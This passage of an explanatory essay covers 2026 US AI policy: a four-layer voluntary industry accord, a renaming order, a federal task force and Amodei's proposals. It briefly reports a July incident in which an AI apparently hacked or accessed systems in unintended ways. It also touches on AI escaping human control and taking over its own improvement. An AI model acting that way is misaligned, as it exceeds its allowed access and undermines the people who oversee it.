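- controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to keep the models from hacking systems;
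- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. So each company can presumably choose an auditor it likes. The outside auditor is also a weaker check than Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have permanent access and examine how a company trains its models. None of the four layers limits the pace of development.

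The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as calling the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. It also quotes the signatories as saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Nvidia signed the accord a week after Huang had put the chance of doomsday at 0%, and Trump signed it although he had called the danger a hoax. The accord covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and whether models work as intended. People can want controls on these without believing in extinction, so the signatures don't show that anyone changed his mind about superintelligence.

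According to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Federal agencies must use the new term in their documents where the law allows, and the order calls for a federal definition within 60 days. Until the term is defined, an official warning about "super intelligence" may refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

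### Developments since October

STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high".

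The task force may still lead to binding rules. It may consider a law requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and cases in which someone bypasses a model's safety restrictions, according to press accounts of its charter relayed in UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. It will also study the effects of too much regulation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that a task force is no substitute for legislation.

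In his November essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, the one step it promised to take alone. He also proposes a five-part law that includes speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. He welcomes an arrangement for Washington and Beijing to report incidents to each other.

American policy has moved further than Trump's language suggests. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's order on AI. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. PPC Land calls this a full circle in 17 months. The accord and the task force followed. For now, though, the changes are mostly voluntary for companies. They don't have to submit their models for review or honour the accord, and a task force's report isn't law.

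### Whether the wording made a difference

Nobody can tell how much Amodei's essay, let alone its wording, influenced the accord that came 17 days later. The government was already moving towards more oversight, since the June order came three months before the essay and a month before the July attack. In September, Trump also had to deal with the resignations, falling share prices, a visit from China's president and the approach of November's midterm elections, with polls showing wide support for regulation.

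In the accord, the companies promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is close to a description of what happened in July. They make no promise about unforeseeable minds or human extinction in any of the four layers. This is slight evidence that a concrete incident shaped the commitments more than any claim about the unknown did. But hacking may simply have been the one danger on which Trump, Huang and Amodei could agree.

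Altman's tone changed in a similar way. In June 2025 he wrote that the singularity would be gentle, and in September 2026 he told Fortune that AI could escape human control. The incident at his company came between the two statements, but so did fifteen months of progress and considerable pressure from employees and rivals.

Controlled experiments on leaders would be hard to run because there are so few of them. If Yale had randomly given half of the 119 chief executives it polled a warning about unpredictability and the other half a warning about observed misconduct, it could have reliably detected only a difference of at least about 26 percentage points between the groups. The result would also show only what the executives said in an anonymous poll, not what they did at their companies.
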